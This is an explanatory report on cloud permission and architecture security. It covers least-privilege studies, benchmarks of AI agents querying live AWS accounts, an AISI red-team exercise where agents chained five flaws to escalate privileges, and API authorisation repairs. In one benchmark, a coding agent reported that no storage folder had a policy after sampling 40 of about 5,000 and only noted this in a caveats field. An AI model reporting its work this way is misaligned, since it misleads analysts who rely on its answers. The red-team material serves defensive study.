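One application in the study used five functions to manage a list of tasks. All five had the same six database permissions, which meant the function that displayed tasks could also delete them. Each function needed only one permission, so the application held 30 permissions and needed 5.

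Of the 789 applications, 376 (47.7 per cent) had more permissions than they needed, according to PrivLess. The median application had 9 permissions and needed 1. In 699 of the 789, a single policy covered every function, as in the task list.

Yeboah-Duako and Datta also calculate that the applications could do without 99.65 per cent of their permissions. This figure is less informative than the median because it depends mostly on wildcards (patterns such as "every storage action"). The 184 applications with wildcards account for about 98 per cent of all the permissions in the study. The total also depends on how many actions a wildcard covers, and the paper gives that number for AWS's main storage service as 106 in one place and 229 in another. Applications without wildcards could do without 62 per cent of their permissions.

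The paper's most worrying claim is that 18.8 per cent of applications hold privilege escalation capabilities they don't need, but its figures are inconsistent. It gives the corresponding count as 93, which is 11.8 per cent of the 789 applications. It also describes those 93 as all the applications that hold such permissions and finds that 19 applications need them, so the number with unneeded permissions could be as low as 74, or 9.4 per cent.

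PrivLess also identifies these capabilities by keywords in the permission's name, without checking whether an intruder could use them. Permission to take on another role is useless to an intruder if the caller isn't allowed to assume any role, so some of these applications may have no edge to a stronger principal. Others may have edges that the keywords miss.

To see whether the smaller policies worked, Yeboah-Duako and Datta tried to run five applications under both the original and the reduced policy, but one wouldn't deploy. In a local imitation of AWS, 29 of the 31 functions in the other four behaved the same under both policies, including some that failed under both. On AWS itself, 21 did. Deployment problems blocked nine of the other ten, and PrivLess caused the last failure by missing a call made through a third-party library.

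That is the main gap in PrivLess, and a model might fill it by recognising what the library does. *KubeGuard* (2025) already uses a model to suggest tighter Kubernetes settings from configuration files and activity logs. But removing a permission that the application needs would break it, so somebody would have to test the model's suggestions in the same way.

### Asking a model about a live cloud account

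PrivLess works on one application's files. An established company may have thousands of roles and storage folders, some of which nobody has described in any file. Several recent tests let models query live accounts. Most of these tests come from Sola Security, which sells a product for this purpose.

In *Coding Agents Aren't Enough!*, Goldberg, Engelberg and colleagues (2026) gave two general coding agents, Claude Code running Opus 4.8 and Codex running GPT-6 Astra, read-only access to a real AWS environment. The agents answered 28 questions, as did Sola's product, which runs on the cheaper Sonnet 4.6 but queries a graph of the environment that Sola built in advance. For each question, the researchers pooled the facts the three systems reported, weighted them by their importance to security, and calculated the share each system found.

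| Question | Claude Code | Codex | Sola |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which identities give an intruder the widest reach? | 34% | 40% | 81% |
| What are the attack paths to privileged roles? | 44% | 46% | 83% |
| Which roles can read the storage folders? | 25% | 21% | 69% |
| Who can decrypt data with the encryption keys? | 10% | 11% | 22% |
| What can the riskiest role reach? | 42% | 44% | 45% |
| Average of all 28 questions | 34% | 28% | 55% |

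The agents did almost as well as Sola's product on questions about a single role but fell far behind when they had to list every role or path. This suggests that they can follow permissions from a given starting point but don't examine enough starting points, much like the unstructured agent that Duarte and colleagues compared with ABSENTIA.

In one answer, Claude Code stated that no storage folder had its own policy. It had sampled 40 of about 5,000 folders, and mentioned this only in a separate caveats field. In fact, 65 folders had policies that granted read access to anyone. An account-wide block on public access can override such policies, so some may have been harmless, but an analyst reading the answer would have had no reason to check. Goldberg and colleagues call this pattern "sample-and-generalise". They saw it in both agents but didn't measure how often it occurs.

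The comparison probably favours Sola. Its researchers designed the test and left both agents in their default state, without the add-ons a security team might install. They also deliberately gave no hint in the questions that they wanted a complete list. Telling the agents to count the folders and check every one might have helped a good deal. But the scores exclude any fact that all three systems missed, so the agents' true recall is probably lower than the table suggests.

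Part of the difficulty is matching identities across systems. An employee may have one name in the personnel database, another in the login service and a third in AWS, with no record that all three names belong to the same person. *Cross-Vendor Sola ISPM Benchmark* (Yavin, Engelberg and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 50 questions that required this kind of matching across eight platforms. Opus 4.8 scored 0.58 for correctness when it explored the data unaided. Its score rose to 0.68 with descriptions of the database tables, to 0.73 with a map of how the tables connect, and to 0.78 with worked examples as well.

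For all four models Yavin and colleagues tested, the plain table descriptions improved results more than adding the map did, though the researchers attribute most of the gain to the map. A company could therefore get much of the benefit by giving an agent decent documentation.

There is less evidence on Kubernetes. Goldberg and colleagues cite the ITBench benchmark, in which agents resolved 25.2 per cent of compliance and security scenarios in live clusters. They also cite an experiment by Farooq Shaikh on flaws whose repair depends on how the running programs connect. The share of correct repairs rose from 11.1 to 78.0 per cent when the model received a description of those connections. The share didn't change for flaws where the connections were irrelevant, so the longer prompt alone doesn't explain the gain.

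### The AI Security Institute's test on its own platform

Unlike the tests above, an exercise by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, required agents to use the paths they found. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes this exercise, a two-week search of the platform where AISI's researchers run their experiments. The teams worked in a separate staging copy on AWS, which held no real data but had the same weaknesses and monitoring as the real platform.

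They assumed the attacker already had command-line access to one virtual machine, with an ordinary researcher's permissions. The attacker could be a dishonest employee or an outsider who had stolen a researcher's login. The attacker's goals were to gain permissions that researchers don't have, reach other researchers' data, and steal credentials. They therefore examined only how well the platform contained an attacker who was already inside.

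The teams tried three approaches, each taking more human effort to set up than the last. First, they gave a commercial coding agent the platform's source code and told it to act as a security reviewer. Second, they built an autonomous agent with Inspect, AISI's open-source testing framework, and ran it in the staging environment with a researcher's access. Third, a security researcher worked alongside a coding agent, approving each action before it ran and following up the most promising leads by hand while the agent kept searching.

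Source review produced the most reports of "high" or "critical" flaws and the most noise. An engineer who knew the code found that many of the reported flaws were less serious than the model had claimed, or that nobody could exploit them. Some were deliberate compromises by the designers. Others were covered by a safeguard elsewhere in the code that the model hadn't checked for. AISI's most experienced engineers had to sort the reports, so source review took the most human time, although it was the easiest approach to start.

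The autonomous agent and the researcher working with a model both found a more important flaw in how the platform isolated users from each other. An ordinary user could combine five steps to gain extra permissions and then move laterally, from one compromised part of the system to another, into other users' programs and data. The victims didn't have to click on anything. One model found this path using less than £150 of tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000.

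AISI has fixed the flaw and hasn't published the steps. Its engineers could follow the path once they saw it, but found it unintuitive and thought a routine review would probably have missed it. A reviewer who looks at one setting at a time has little reason to object to any of the five, because each may be a minor weakness alone. The agent could try a step, see what it gained, and look for the next one from there.

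The £150 covers only the model's tokens, not the salaries of the people who built the test and checked the results, and AISI doesn't report how many runs failed. AISI also doesn't name the models, but it says that each one found something worth fixing, that they had different strengths, and that the most capable ones could chain flaws together. A company that can't get the best model would therefore probably still benefit from a search, but it might find its weaknesses one at a time and not see how an attacker could combine them.

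A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity. A more advanced one, which scans the cloud environment and runs a small sensor on each machine, flagged repeated attempts to take on other credentials and some unexpected network traffic. This is encouraging, but AISI doesn't say whether the alerts came early enough for someone to stop the attack. An agent in a quiet staging environment may also stand out more than it would among hundreds of busy researchers.

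A model with access to the live environment can do some of the sorting that took AISI's engineers so long. In *Contextualization of Third-Party Cloud Security Findings*, Goldberg and Engelberg (2026) had an agent reassess 9,967 findings that two commercial scanners had rated "high". These scanners give every violation of a rule the same rating, wherever it occurs. The agent lowered 58.5 per cent of the ratings and raised 16.6 per cent. For example, it lowered the rating of one firewall rule to "medium" because, although the rule admitted traffic from anywhere to an administrative port, everything behind it was reachable only from inside the company.

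In about half of the cases, the fact that decided the rating was outside the flagged resource, which helps explain why AISI's source reviewer overrated so many flaws. Goldberg and Engelberg, who also work for Sola, checked the deciding facts against the live environment. They confirmed 99.4 per cent of those they could test, or 82 per cent if every untested fact counts as wrong. This shows that the agent mostly had its facts right, but not that its ratings were better, since nobody yet knows which flaws attackers will use.

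### Why chains reward reliability

An attacker needs all five steps of a path like AISI's. If each step succeeds with probability p, and the steps are statistically independent, the whole path succeeds with probability p⁵:

- at 90 per cent a step, 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, or 59 per cent;
- at 60 per cent a step, 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08, or 8 per cent.

An agent that is one and a half times as reliable at each step completes the path more than seven times as often, so a modest improvement in models can greatly expand the attacks they can finish. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 81 papers and listed weak performance on multi-stage attacks among the main open problems.

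Retries make an agent considerably more likely to complete the path. If a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, an agent that can try each step twice raises its success rate per step from 60 to 84 per cent and completes the path 42 per cent of the time. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that models get further on simulated networks with a larger budget, and retries may be part of the reason.

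Multiplying the average success rates of the steps can make a system look much safer than it is, because real steps are rarely statistically independent. An agent that understands how a platform works tends to succeed at every step, while one that misunderstands it tends to fail at several. Suppose half of all runs succeed at every step and the other half succeed at only 20 per cent of them. The average success rate is still 60 per cent per step, but half of the runs complete the path.

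The same multiplication applies to a path that a model has traced only by reading files. If the model is right about each link 90 per cent of the time, a five-link path has a 41 per cent chance of containing at least one mistake. Trying the path in a staging copy shows whether it works, which is probably why AISI found its live approaches more conclusive than source review.

Defenders need to break only one link to block a path. If the firm removes the export job's permission to replace the deployment program's code, the probability of that step falls to zero, and so does the probability of every path that depends on it. A partial repair also helps. If each of five steps has a 90 per cent chance of success, reducing one to 10 per cent cuts the chance of completing the path from 59 to 7 per cent. This assumes that there is no way around the repaired step, so the firm should search the graph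 again after each change. It should also give priority to links that many paths share.

A long path also gives monitoring more chances to detect the attack. If each attempt independently has a 20 per cent chance of raising an alert, five attempts will raise at least one 67 per cent of the time, and ten attempts 89 per cent of the time. An unreliable agent needs more retries, so it is more likely to be detected than one that succeeds at every step the first time. AISI's agent was detected after it repeatedly tried to take on other credentials.

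## Why does a monolithic design make a single flaw more damaging?

An intruder needed five steps to reach other users' data on AISI's platform. One step may be enough in the invoicing firm's software, because someone who takes over the search function can use the shared credentials to read payments and staff accounts.

### Three kinds of monolith

Engineers usually call a system monolithic if all its functions run as one program. For security, it is more useful to ask separately whether the functions share a process, a database or a set of credentials, because they can share any of these without the others.

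A process is a running program with its own memory, which the operating system stops other programs from reading. If a flaw lets an intruder run code in a process, the intruder can read the data and passwords of every function in it. A shared database keeps all the data behind one server. If the functions also share credentials, that server can't distinguish between them, so it has to give each function every permission that any of them needs.

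Credentials usually matter most, because they determine what data an intruder can fetch. Running ten functions in separate processes adds little protection if they all log in as the same database administrator. A single database can be reasonably safe if each function has its own account, limited to the tables it uses, although a flaw in the database server would still expose everything. But if all the functions share a process, an intruder who can run code there may find every account's password in memory.

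Separation limits what an intruder can reach beyond the part that has the flaw. It would not stop the firm's invoice route from leaking other customers' invoices, which would happen just as easily if the route ran in its own process with its own database.

The usual meaning of "monolith" can hide these differences. For *An Empirical Comparison of Monolithic and Microservices Architectures for an E-Commerce Application*, Katole (2026) built the same online shop twice, once as a single program and once as microservices, which are small programs that communicate over a network. Both versions used one shared database, so the microservices version divided its processes but not its data.

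A model can look for signs of each kind of sharing. It should also check the network, which determines which parts an intruder can reach.

| What the parts share | Signs in the files | Why the signs may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Modules that import each other's internal functions, and one start-up command for everything | Such imports are normal, and the risk depends on what the process holds |
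| Database | The same database address in every part's settings | Limited accounts may already keep the tables apart |
| Credentials | The same account or secret in several configuration files | The deployment system may substitute a different password for each part |
| Network | No rules about which machines may connect to which | Somebody may have set the rules in the cloud provider's control panel |

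### How much separation can save

Suppose a system has ten components that each hold a tenth of the data, and each has a 2 per cent chance of containing a flaw that an attacker can exploit. If the flaws are statistically independent, the chance that at least one component has one is:

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.183, or 18.3 per cent

If any flaw exposes everything, the expected exposure (the average share of the data exposed, over many such systems) is also 18.3 per cent. If each flaw exposes only its own component's tenth, the expected exposure is:

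10 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.02, or 2 per cent

A break-in is equally likely in both designs, but the average break-in exposes all of the data in the monolithic design and about 11 per cent in the divided one. Sharing a credential can undo the benefit of dividing the system, even if everything else stays separate.

| Design | Chance that some data is exposed | Expected exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Any flaw exposes everything | 18.3% | 18.3% |
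| Each flaw exposes one tenth | 18.3% | 2% |
| Separate parts, but one credential opens all ten | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| Separate parts, but one credential opens four of them | 18.3% | 4.3% |
| Separate parts, each twice as likely to have a flaw | 33.5% | 4% |

These figures are based on the assumptions that attackers find and use every flaw, and that a flaw exposes everything its component can reach. The second assumption overstates what flaws like the one in the invoice route expose. The calculation also treats all data as equally valuable, but the firm would rather lose a tenth of its data containing logos than a tenth containing bank details.

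The assumption that flaws are independent affects only the result for the monolithic design. In the separated design, each piece of data has a 2 per cent chance of exposure however the flaws are related. If all ten components use the same library, and a flaw in that library is the only danger, then either all ten are vulnerable or none is, and the expected exposure is 2 per cent in both designs. *Security Challenges of Complex Space Applications* (2024), which draws on interviews with experts, similarly says that compromising one microservice doesn't automatically compromise the others, but that the same faulty code may be present in several. In most real systems, components probably share some flaws but not others.

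The 2 per cent figure also holds only if the boundaries are perfect. If one break-in in ten spread to the whole system, the expected exposure would be just under 4 per cent, still far below 18.3 per cent, so imperfect separation can be well worthwhile.

### Evidence that separation contains damage

The kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware. Linux's kernel includes device drivers, file systems and network code, which together came to about 26 million lines in 2018. A mistake in the driver for an obscure device can therefore give an attacker control of the whole machine. A microkernel keeps only the most basic functions in the privileged part and runs the rest as separate programs with limited permissions. One microkernel, seL4, has about 9,000 lines, few enough that researchers have proved mathematically that the code meets its specification.

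Biggs, Lee and Heiser (2018), in *The Jury Is In*, examined all 115 Linux flaws that had a critical severity rating in late 2017. They imagined an operating system with all of Linux's features, built on seL4, and asked what each flaw could do there to a security-critical application that used the network, stored files and displayed output. Two of them classified each flaw independently, and the third settled disagreements. Three flaws lacked enough information to classify. The results for the other 112 were:

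| Effect of the flaw in the microkernel design | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None on the application | 33 | 29% |
| None, provided the kernel has been proved correct | 12 | 11% |
| Can only interrupt a particular service | 19 | 17% |
| Can still expose or alter data, but not take over the whole system | 43 | 38% |
| Same as in Linux | 5 | 4% |

Biggs and colleagues emphasise that 96 per cent of the flaws would no longer be critical. For a company worried about stolen data, the 57 per cent in the first three rows is a better guide, because flaws in the fourth row may still expose data. For example, an attacker who compromises the file system may still be able to read the application's files unless the application encrypts them with a key that the file system can't reach. One of the five unaffected flaws, in a touchscreen driver, let an attacker rewrite the phone's start-up software and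 so take control before the kernel loaded.

The percentages are predictions about a system nobody had built. Biggs and colleagues did the scoring themselves, and Heiser helped develop seL4. The team also assumed that the application's programmers had designed it to distrust the services it used, but most existing applications aren't designed that way. They put the statistical uncertainty at about nine percentage points. In *seL4*, Heiser (2026) acknowledges that a microkernel doesn't remove every route of attack, and cites critical vulnerabilities in three commercial systems built on microkernels.

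Microkernels had a reputation for being slow, because a request to another program takes longer than a call within the kernel. In *Why change the kernel ...?*, Heiser (2025) roughly estimates the extra work at about 4 per cent for a program that makes 61,000 requests a second to the operating system, based on the time it takes to switch between programs.

OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to remote computers, once handled each connection in a server process with full administrative privileges, so a mistake in the code that read network messages could give a stranger control of the machine. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, split that process in two. An unprivileged child process handles all network communication, while a small privileged process, the monitor, performs the few operations that need special permissions.

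Before login, the child can't open any of the machine's files. When it needs the server's digital signature, it requests one from the monitor, which signs the data without sharing the key. The monitor accepts only requests that make sense at that stage of the connection and shuts down if it receives any other. After login, the child has only the user's permissions.

About two thirds of OpenSSH's code now runs without special privileges. Provos and colleagues suggest that about two thirds of future mistakes would therefore not lead to privilege escalation, though this assumes that mistakes are evenly spread through the code. They also list five earlier flaws that could have given an attacker full control, and the new design limits the damage from all five. Some of these flaws were unknown when they designed it, so they can't have tailored the design to them. One was in an outside compression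 library, so reviewing OpenSSH's own code would not have found it.

Splitting OpenSSH changed about 950 of its 44,000 existing lines, added about 3,000 new ones and caused no noticeable delay. It also created an interface between the monitor and the child process, which needs careful auditing because an intruder in the child can attack the monitor through it. The intruder can also still open network connections from the child, and might exploit other machines that trust anything from the server's address. OpenSSH's documentation now describes privilege separation as mandatory.

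Web browsers went through a similar change on a much larger scale. Chrome already displayed pages in processes with few privileges, but pages from different websites could share one. A malicious page that exploited a flaw in its process could read data from a bank's page in the same process. *Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) describes how Google restricted each process to a single website. A separate, more privileged process checks requests for data such as saved passwords and refuses those from the wrong site's process.

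The main evidence is a set of 94 bugs, reported between 2014 and 2018, that let one site read another's pages. Site isolation mitigates these bugs by design, except for some data it doesn't protect. Chrome received nine reports of bugs that bypassed the separation between sites in the six months before it adopted site isolation, and two in the six months after. This fall is weaker evidence because the numbers are small and bug hunters may have turned to other targets.

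Site isolation also helps against Spectre, a type of attack that reads other data in the same process by exploiting how processors work. The attack doesn't need a bug in the browser, so fixing browser bugs can't prevent it. Site isolation moves the valuable data to another process, which protects it as long as the hardware and operating system prevent leaks between processes.

Chrome's version required almost 450,000 lines of code and used 9 to 13 per cent more memory. It doesn't isolate everything, because websites routinely display images from other sites. Reis and colleagues mention 14 bugs that let attackers steal images or media, and they also fixed a bug that let an attacker's page into a victim site's process. Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document* says the feature has been on by default for all sites on desktop since Chrome 67, and on Android since Chrome 77 for sites that users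 log into. Mozilla began rolling out its own version in 2021, as The Hacker News (2021) reported.

The percentages from these three cases wouldn't apply to an invoicing system. In OpenSSH and Chrome, the designers separated things that had very different reasons to be trusted, such as a stranger's network messages and the machine's private key. Splitting two functions that handle the same data for the same people would probably achieve much less.

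### The case against splitting

Splitting a system also creates new things to attack. Functions within one program call each other in memory, where outsiders can't call them directly. *Microservices* (2016) warns that turning these functions into network APIs can send an application's attack surface "through the roof". *SoK* (2022), a study of practitioners' views on microservice security, adds that a migration can expose code that nobody meant outsiders to reach. If the invoicing firm's function for marking an invoice as paid had relied on its caller to check permissions, it would become dangerous as soon as other programs could call it directly.

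The new connections also need protection. The parts of a monolith share a trust boundary, whereas every call between microservices needs authentication, encryption and logging, according to *Balancing Microservices and Monolithic Architectures* (2026). A service mesh, which routes these calls through small programs that all apply the same policy, reduces the work for each service, but someone has to configure the mesh and manage its certificates. Ten services form 45 possible pairs, and every pair that communicates needs a rule about which requests each may send the other.

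Permission checks are particularly easy to get wrong when several services each assume that another has done them. *Detecting Privilege Escalation in Polyglot Microservices via Agentic Program Analysis* (Li, Chong and colleagues, 2026) reports an example in Mall4cloud, a popular open-source application. In the paper's simplified version, a user asks to change her role to developer, and the request passes through three services. The services check that she has logged in and that she may change roles, but none checks which role she requested, so she can request the administrator role and get it. Each service's check looks reasonable on its own, and no single service contains the whole decision.

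Li and colleagues built a system called NEO to find privilege escalation flaws in microservice applications. A language model identifies the operations that need protection, conventional program analysis traces how requests reach them across services, and the model assesses whether the checks along the way are adequate. In a study of 25 open-source applications, NEO found 24 previously unknown flaws. On the four applications with known flaws, it found 85 per cent of them, and 81 per cent of the flaws it reported were real.

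This shows that microservices often have authorisation flaws, but not that they have more than monoliths, because the study didn't include any monoliths. *Microservice Vulnerability Analysis* (Jayalath, Ahmad and colleagues, 2024), which collected 126 kinds of vulnerability from 62 studies and scanned four microservice applications, has the same limitation. It does identify a serious weakness in the case for splitting, since stolen credentials can still let an attacker compromise a whole cluster of services. A company can therefore take on all the extra complexity and still have the 18.3 per cent exposure.

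Direct comparisons of the two designs tend to measure things other than security. Katole found that the two versions of the shop performed similarly with 50 simulated users. With 100, the microservices version handled 5.4 per cent more requests and had 25 per cent lower average delay. *Does Migrating a Monolithic System to Microservices Decrease the Technical Debt?* (Lenarduzzi, Lomio and colleagues, 2019) used more than four years of one company's project history to study how a migration affected the quality of its code. Neither study compared how many security flaws the designs had or how much damage a break-in could do.

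Without such a comparison, the arithmetic can be used to weigh the objection roughly. Splitting would have to raise each component's chance of a flaw from 2 per cent to 18.3 per cent for the expected exposure to match the monolith's. A ninefold increase seems unlikely for a competent team that adds a few well-chosen boundaries. It is more plausible for a small firm that turns one program into forty services and has nobody to maintain the rules between them. Even a successful split may cause more incidents, as the last row of the exposure table shows, and each incident takes time to investigate even if it exposes little data.

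### Can models recognise a monolithic design?

Few studies have tested this directly. Jafari and colleagues asked models to find weaknesses in designs, but all five of their categories concerned authorisation. In the closest tests, models have to recognise architectural patterns but not judge whether those patterns are secure.

Duarte (2025), in *Automated Microservice Pattern Instance Detection Using Infrastructure-as-Code Artifacts and Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o mini the configuration files of 22 projects and descriptions of 24 patterns, including "shared database" and "database per service". The model ran three times on each project, and 83 per cent of the patterns it reported with high certainty were present. But in two of the three runs on one project, it wrongly reported that each service had its own database. A security reviewer who believed this would overlook the kind of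 sharing that makes a break-in worse. The test didn't measure how many patterns the model missed.

A larger test did. *Can an LLM Detect Instances of Microservice Infrastructure Patterns?* (Duarte, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) ran a later version of the tool, MicroPAD, on 190 repositories and compared its answers with those of people who had worked on the code. MicroPAD, using GPT-5 nano, looked for nine patterns with 49.6 per cent precision and 32.8 per cent recall. It was right in 79.5 per cent of its decisions, but answering "absent" every time would have been right in about 80 per cent.

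These results are weak evidence about the best current models, because GPT-5 nano is a small, cheap model and MicroPAD let it read only 20 files for each pattern. None of the nine patterns concerned shared databases or credentials. MicroPAD did best on patterns that leave a distinctive file, such as one that describes a software container, but a missing boundary leaves no such file. To establish that every function uses the same database account, a model has to compare settings from all over the system, much as it has to look everywhere an ownership check could be before concluding that it is missing.

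A written rule should make the task easier. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations* (2026) reports that models can help detect code that breaks a recorded design decision. If the invoicing firm recorded that only the payment function may open the payment tables, a model could search for exceptions without having to guess whether the sharing was deliberate.

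There is better evidence that models can exploit the consequences of weak separation, as some did on AISI's own systems. An attacking agent can find a password in one program and use it successfully on the next without recognising that the design is monolithic. A defender does need to recognise this, because changing that one password would leave the rest of the shared access in place.

### Separating an old system

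In April 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a cyber intelligence agency, responded to the newest frontier models by recommending isolation to reduce attack paths. Its advice included network segmentation and designs that "assume breach", which are built to limit the damage when an intruder gets in. The invoicing firm could do this with four kinds of boundary.

**Separate credentials** usually take the least work to add. The export job could have its own database account that can only read invoices. An intruder who took over the job could still copy every invoice, but couldn't use that account to change bank details or read staff logins. The database's log would also show which function had made each change.

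Process isolation makes separate credentials much harder to steal. It is most valuable for code that handles files or messages from strangers, such as a function that reads the logos customers upload. That function could run in its own process with no database password, receive one image at a time and return only the resized version. As in OpenSSH, the interface between the two processes should offer only a few specific operations. If it accepted any database command, an attacker who took over the image process could run those commands without the password.

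**Separate data stores** protect against flaws in the database server and accounts with more access than intended, but they make ordinary work harder. When a customer pays, the firm has to update both the payment and the invoice, and if these are in different databases, one update may succeed while the other fails. The firm might therefore move staff accounts to their own database, since few functions need them, and keep invoices and payments in one database with a separate database account for each.

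**Network segmentation** divides a network into zones and allows only specified connections between them. The export job needs to reach only the invoice database and cloud storage, so the firm can block its other connections. An intruder in the job then can't contact the staff database, even with a valid password for it. But segmentation doesn't stop an attack that uses a permitted connection. It also wouldn't stop the job from using its permission to replace the deployment program's code, because that request would go to the cloud provider, not across the firm's internal network.

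Replacing the whole system at once would be risky, and the firm doesn't need to. It could work in stages:

1. List which functions use the shared account and which tables each one needs. A model can draft this list from the code, and the database's log can reveal uses that it missed.
2. Give each function its own account with the old permissions, so that nothing breaks and the log shows who does what.
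3. Remove the permissions that each function doesn't need, starting with access to payments and staff accounts. Allow for rare jobs, such as the January archive.
4. Disable the old shared account. Until then, anyone who finds its password can bypass all the new restrictions.
5. Move the riskiest functions into their own processes and zones, one at a time, and check permissions at each new interface before opening it.

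The early separations bring most of the benefit. In the system with ten components, fully separating one reduces the expected exposure from 18.3 to 15.2 per cent, and separating five reduces it to 5.8 per cent. Separating the other five would reduce it by less than 4 more percentage points. Each separation removes some data from the shared part and one way into it, so the firm could reasonably stop halfway if the remaining components are hard to split and hold nothing especially sensitive.

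## Which API and permission designs leave less to find and exploit?

Splitting up the invoicing firm's software would limit the damage from a break-in, but it wouldn't fix the invoice route or the export job's role. Fixing both might take an afternoon. It is harder to design the system so that later engineers who have never heard of these flaws don't repeat them.

### Repairing the invoice route

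The route currently runs a query that amounts to this:

```
find the invoice where number = 1042
```

The smallest repair adds a condition:

```
find the invoice where number = 1042
                   and account = the caller's account
```

The server takes the caller's account from her login, never from the request, and searches only that account's invoices. If invoice 1042 belongs to someone else, the query returns no record, so the route can't leak it. Reviewers and models can also verify this fix easily, because the check is in the same line of code as the access it protects.

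But the condition protects only this route. A developer who adds another route can leave the condition out, and her code will still pass every test she is likely to run, because she will test it with her own invoices.

The firm can make the omission much harder by removing routes' direct access to the database. Each route receives an object that represents the caller's account and uses it to fetch invoice 1042. Since no ordinary function can find an invoice without a caller, a programmer who never thinks about ownership still writes a lookup limited to the caller's account. Staff tools that need every customer's invoices use a separate function with a conspicuous name, which reviewers can search for.

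Some databases, including PostgreSQL, can also attach the condition to the invoice table itself, using a feature called row-level security. The server passes the caller's identity to the database, which returns only that caller's rows. The firm can write the rule so that the database returns no rows if the server doesn't identify a caller. The new route would then fail the first time anyone tried it, without leaking any invoices. The server also has to clear the caller's identity between requests, or the next customer's request may run under it.

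The firm would first need to stop using its shared database account. PostgreSQL doesn't apply these rules to administrators or, by default, to the table's owner, and an account used for everything is often one or the other.

None of this protects individual fields. The route should return only listed fields, instead of the whole record, to keep the private staff note from customers. A similar list of the fields customers may change would prevent mass assignment.

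### Refusing by default

Ownership conditions don't determine who may use a route at all, so the firm can also require every route to declare its permitted users, such as "any customer", "account administrators" or "staff". It can prevent the server from starting if a declaration is missing, so that a forgotten check delays a release. An engineer can still wrongly write "any customer" above the route that changes bank details, but a reviewer can read forty declarations in a few minutes.

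One shared component should interpret the declarations. Policy engines such as Open Policy Agent and Cedar do this, as does Google's Zanzibar, which bases its decisions on stored relationships such as "accountant of". *BACGUARD* points out that these engines decide reliably only when they have all the relevant facts, which the application usually has to supply. They also can't protect a route that never calls them.

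Two repairs that Liu and colleagues examined show the value of denying access by default. In March 2023, the developers of OpenEMR, a medical records program, added a check to its prescription pages but passed the shared permission function a name it didn't recognise. The function denied access to everyone, including doctors. A user complained in May, and the developers corrected the name the next day.

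In April 2023, the developers of Apache InLong, a data-integration program, added an ownership check to the function that deletes a data source. They overlooked a neighbouring function that deletes several sources at once. Nobody complained about having too much access, and the second function went without the check for more than three years. Saltzer and Schroeder had predicted in 1975 that mistakes that wrongly refuse access would be noticed quickly, while those that wrongly allow it could go unnoticed.

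A refusal that affects few people can also go unnoticed. Another OpenEMR repair wrongly refused patients whose appointment came first in a list, and that mistake lasted almost two years.

Liu and colleagues also describe a trade-off in where to put a check. A check at the entrance to a group of functions protects all of them, but misses requests that arrive another way. Putting the check beside an operation covers those requests too, but protects only that operation. It makes sense for the invoicing firm to check roles at the entrance and ownership at the data, since customers can reach an invoice through search, the app or an emailed link.

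### Tokens, route lists and rate limits

A thief may be able to use a stolen login token until it expires, so a token that lasts 15 minutes gives him much less time than one that lasts 90 days, unless he has also stolen whatever renews it. Tokens should also grant only the access a program needs. For example, a program that downloads a client's invoices for an accountant should have a token that can read only that client's invoices and can't change bank details.

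A token that lists permissions can go out of date. For example, a token that lists an accountant's clients will still include a client who has dismissed her. The server can avoid this by using the token only to identify her and looking up her current clients at each request.

The firm also needs a complete list of its routes, preferably generated automatically from the code at every build and compared with the API specification. A route that appears only in the code may be a forgotten test page. Any tool that takes its targets from the specification will miss that route, so the firm should document or delete it.

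Rate limits can make copying a whole database impractical, though they can't prevent the first unauthorised read. Barach describes the 2025 McHire incident, in which two researchers logged into a dormant test account on a recruitment platform with "123456" as both username and password. They found a route that returned applicants' records by sequential number. The flaw may have exposed about 64 million records, although the vendor disputes the scale and says the researchers viewed only a handful.

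At 100 requests a second, copying 64 million records would take about a week. At 60 requests an hour, it would take 122 years from one account, but only about six weeks from a thousand. A limit on each account therefore works best where accounts are hard to get. It doesn't stop an attacker who needs only one record, such as a competitor who wants to see one customer's invoice.

### Testing with two identities

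A test that logs in as one customer can't detect the flaw in the invoice route, because every invoice it requests belongs to that customer. Barach's AuthProbe, published in July 2026, uses at least two test users:

1. It searches the API's specification for pairs of routes where one lists objects and the other returns a single object.
2. It logs in as each user, say Alice and Bob, and records the objects that each one's list contains.
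3. It fetches every object as its owner.
4. It requests Alice's objects as Bob, and Bob's as Alice.

AuthProbe reports a leak only if the server signals success and returns a record with the requested identifier. The second condition avoids false alarms from servers that mark an error message as a success. If each of the two users has m objects, the test takes about 4m requests.

Barach tested AuthProbe on a small recruitment API with a deliberate flaw. With three records for each of two users, it detected all six possible leaks between them. It also reached other people's records by trying neighbouring record numbers, and flagged those numbers as predictable. With 50 records per user, the scan took 114 milliseconds, so a company could run it on every build and block any release that fails.

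AuthProbe reported no flaws in a hardened version of the same API. That version checks ownership where it fetches the record and denies access by default. It also uses random identifiers and returns "not found" both for missing records and for records that belong to someone else, so a caller can't learn which records exist. The same measures could be applied to the invoice route.

Barach wrote both versions, so the experiment shows that the method detects the flaw it was built for but provides little evidence about unfamiliar applications. AuthProbe tests only read access, so it would miss nearly half of the cases in Kaur's sample. It also assumes that users may read whatever their list contains. If the firm's list route showed everybody's invoices to every customer, AuthProbe would treat that access as permitted.

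The firm could write a more thorough test itself, trying all forty routes as each of five users: two customers, a current accountant, a dismissed accountant and a support worker. A model can draft the test code, but someone who knows the business should fill in the expected answers for the 200 combinations. Those answers are the intended policy that scanners lack, so they would also make later reviews much easier.

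### Blocking requests at run time

Some companies can't repair an application's code because they bought the application from someone else or no longer employ anyone who understands it. *BACGUARD*, from November 2026, describes a proxy that stands in front of such an application and makes the missing checks.

When a customer requests invoice 1042, the proxy verifies her login, looks up the invoice's owner in the application's database, and refuses the request if she isn't the owner. The proxy derives ownership from the columns that link the database's tables, so nobody has to write the rules by hand. A caller can't change the result by claiming in the request that the invoice is hers. Fixed rules settle most requests, and a language model handles the rest, chiefly by checking whether a response contains other people's data.

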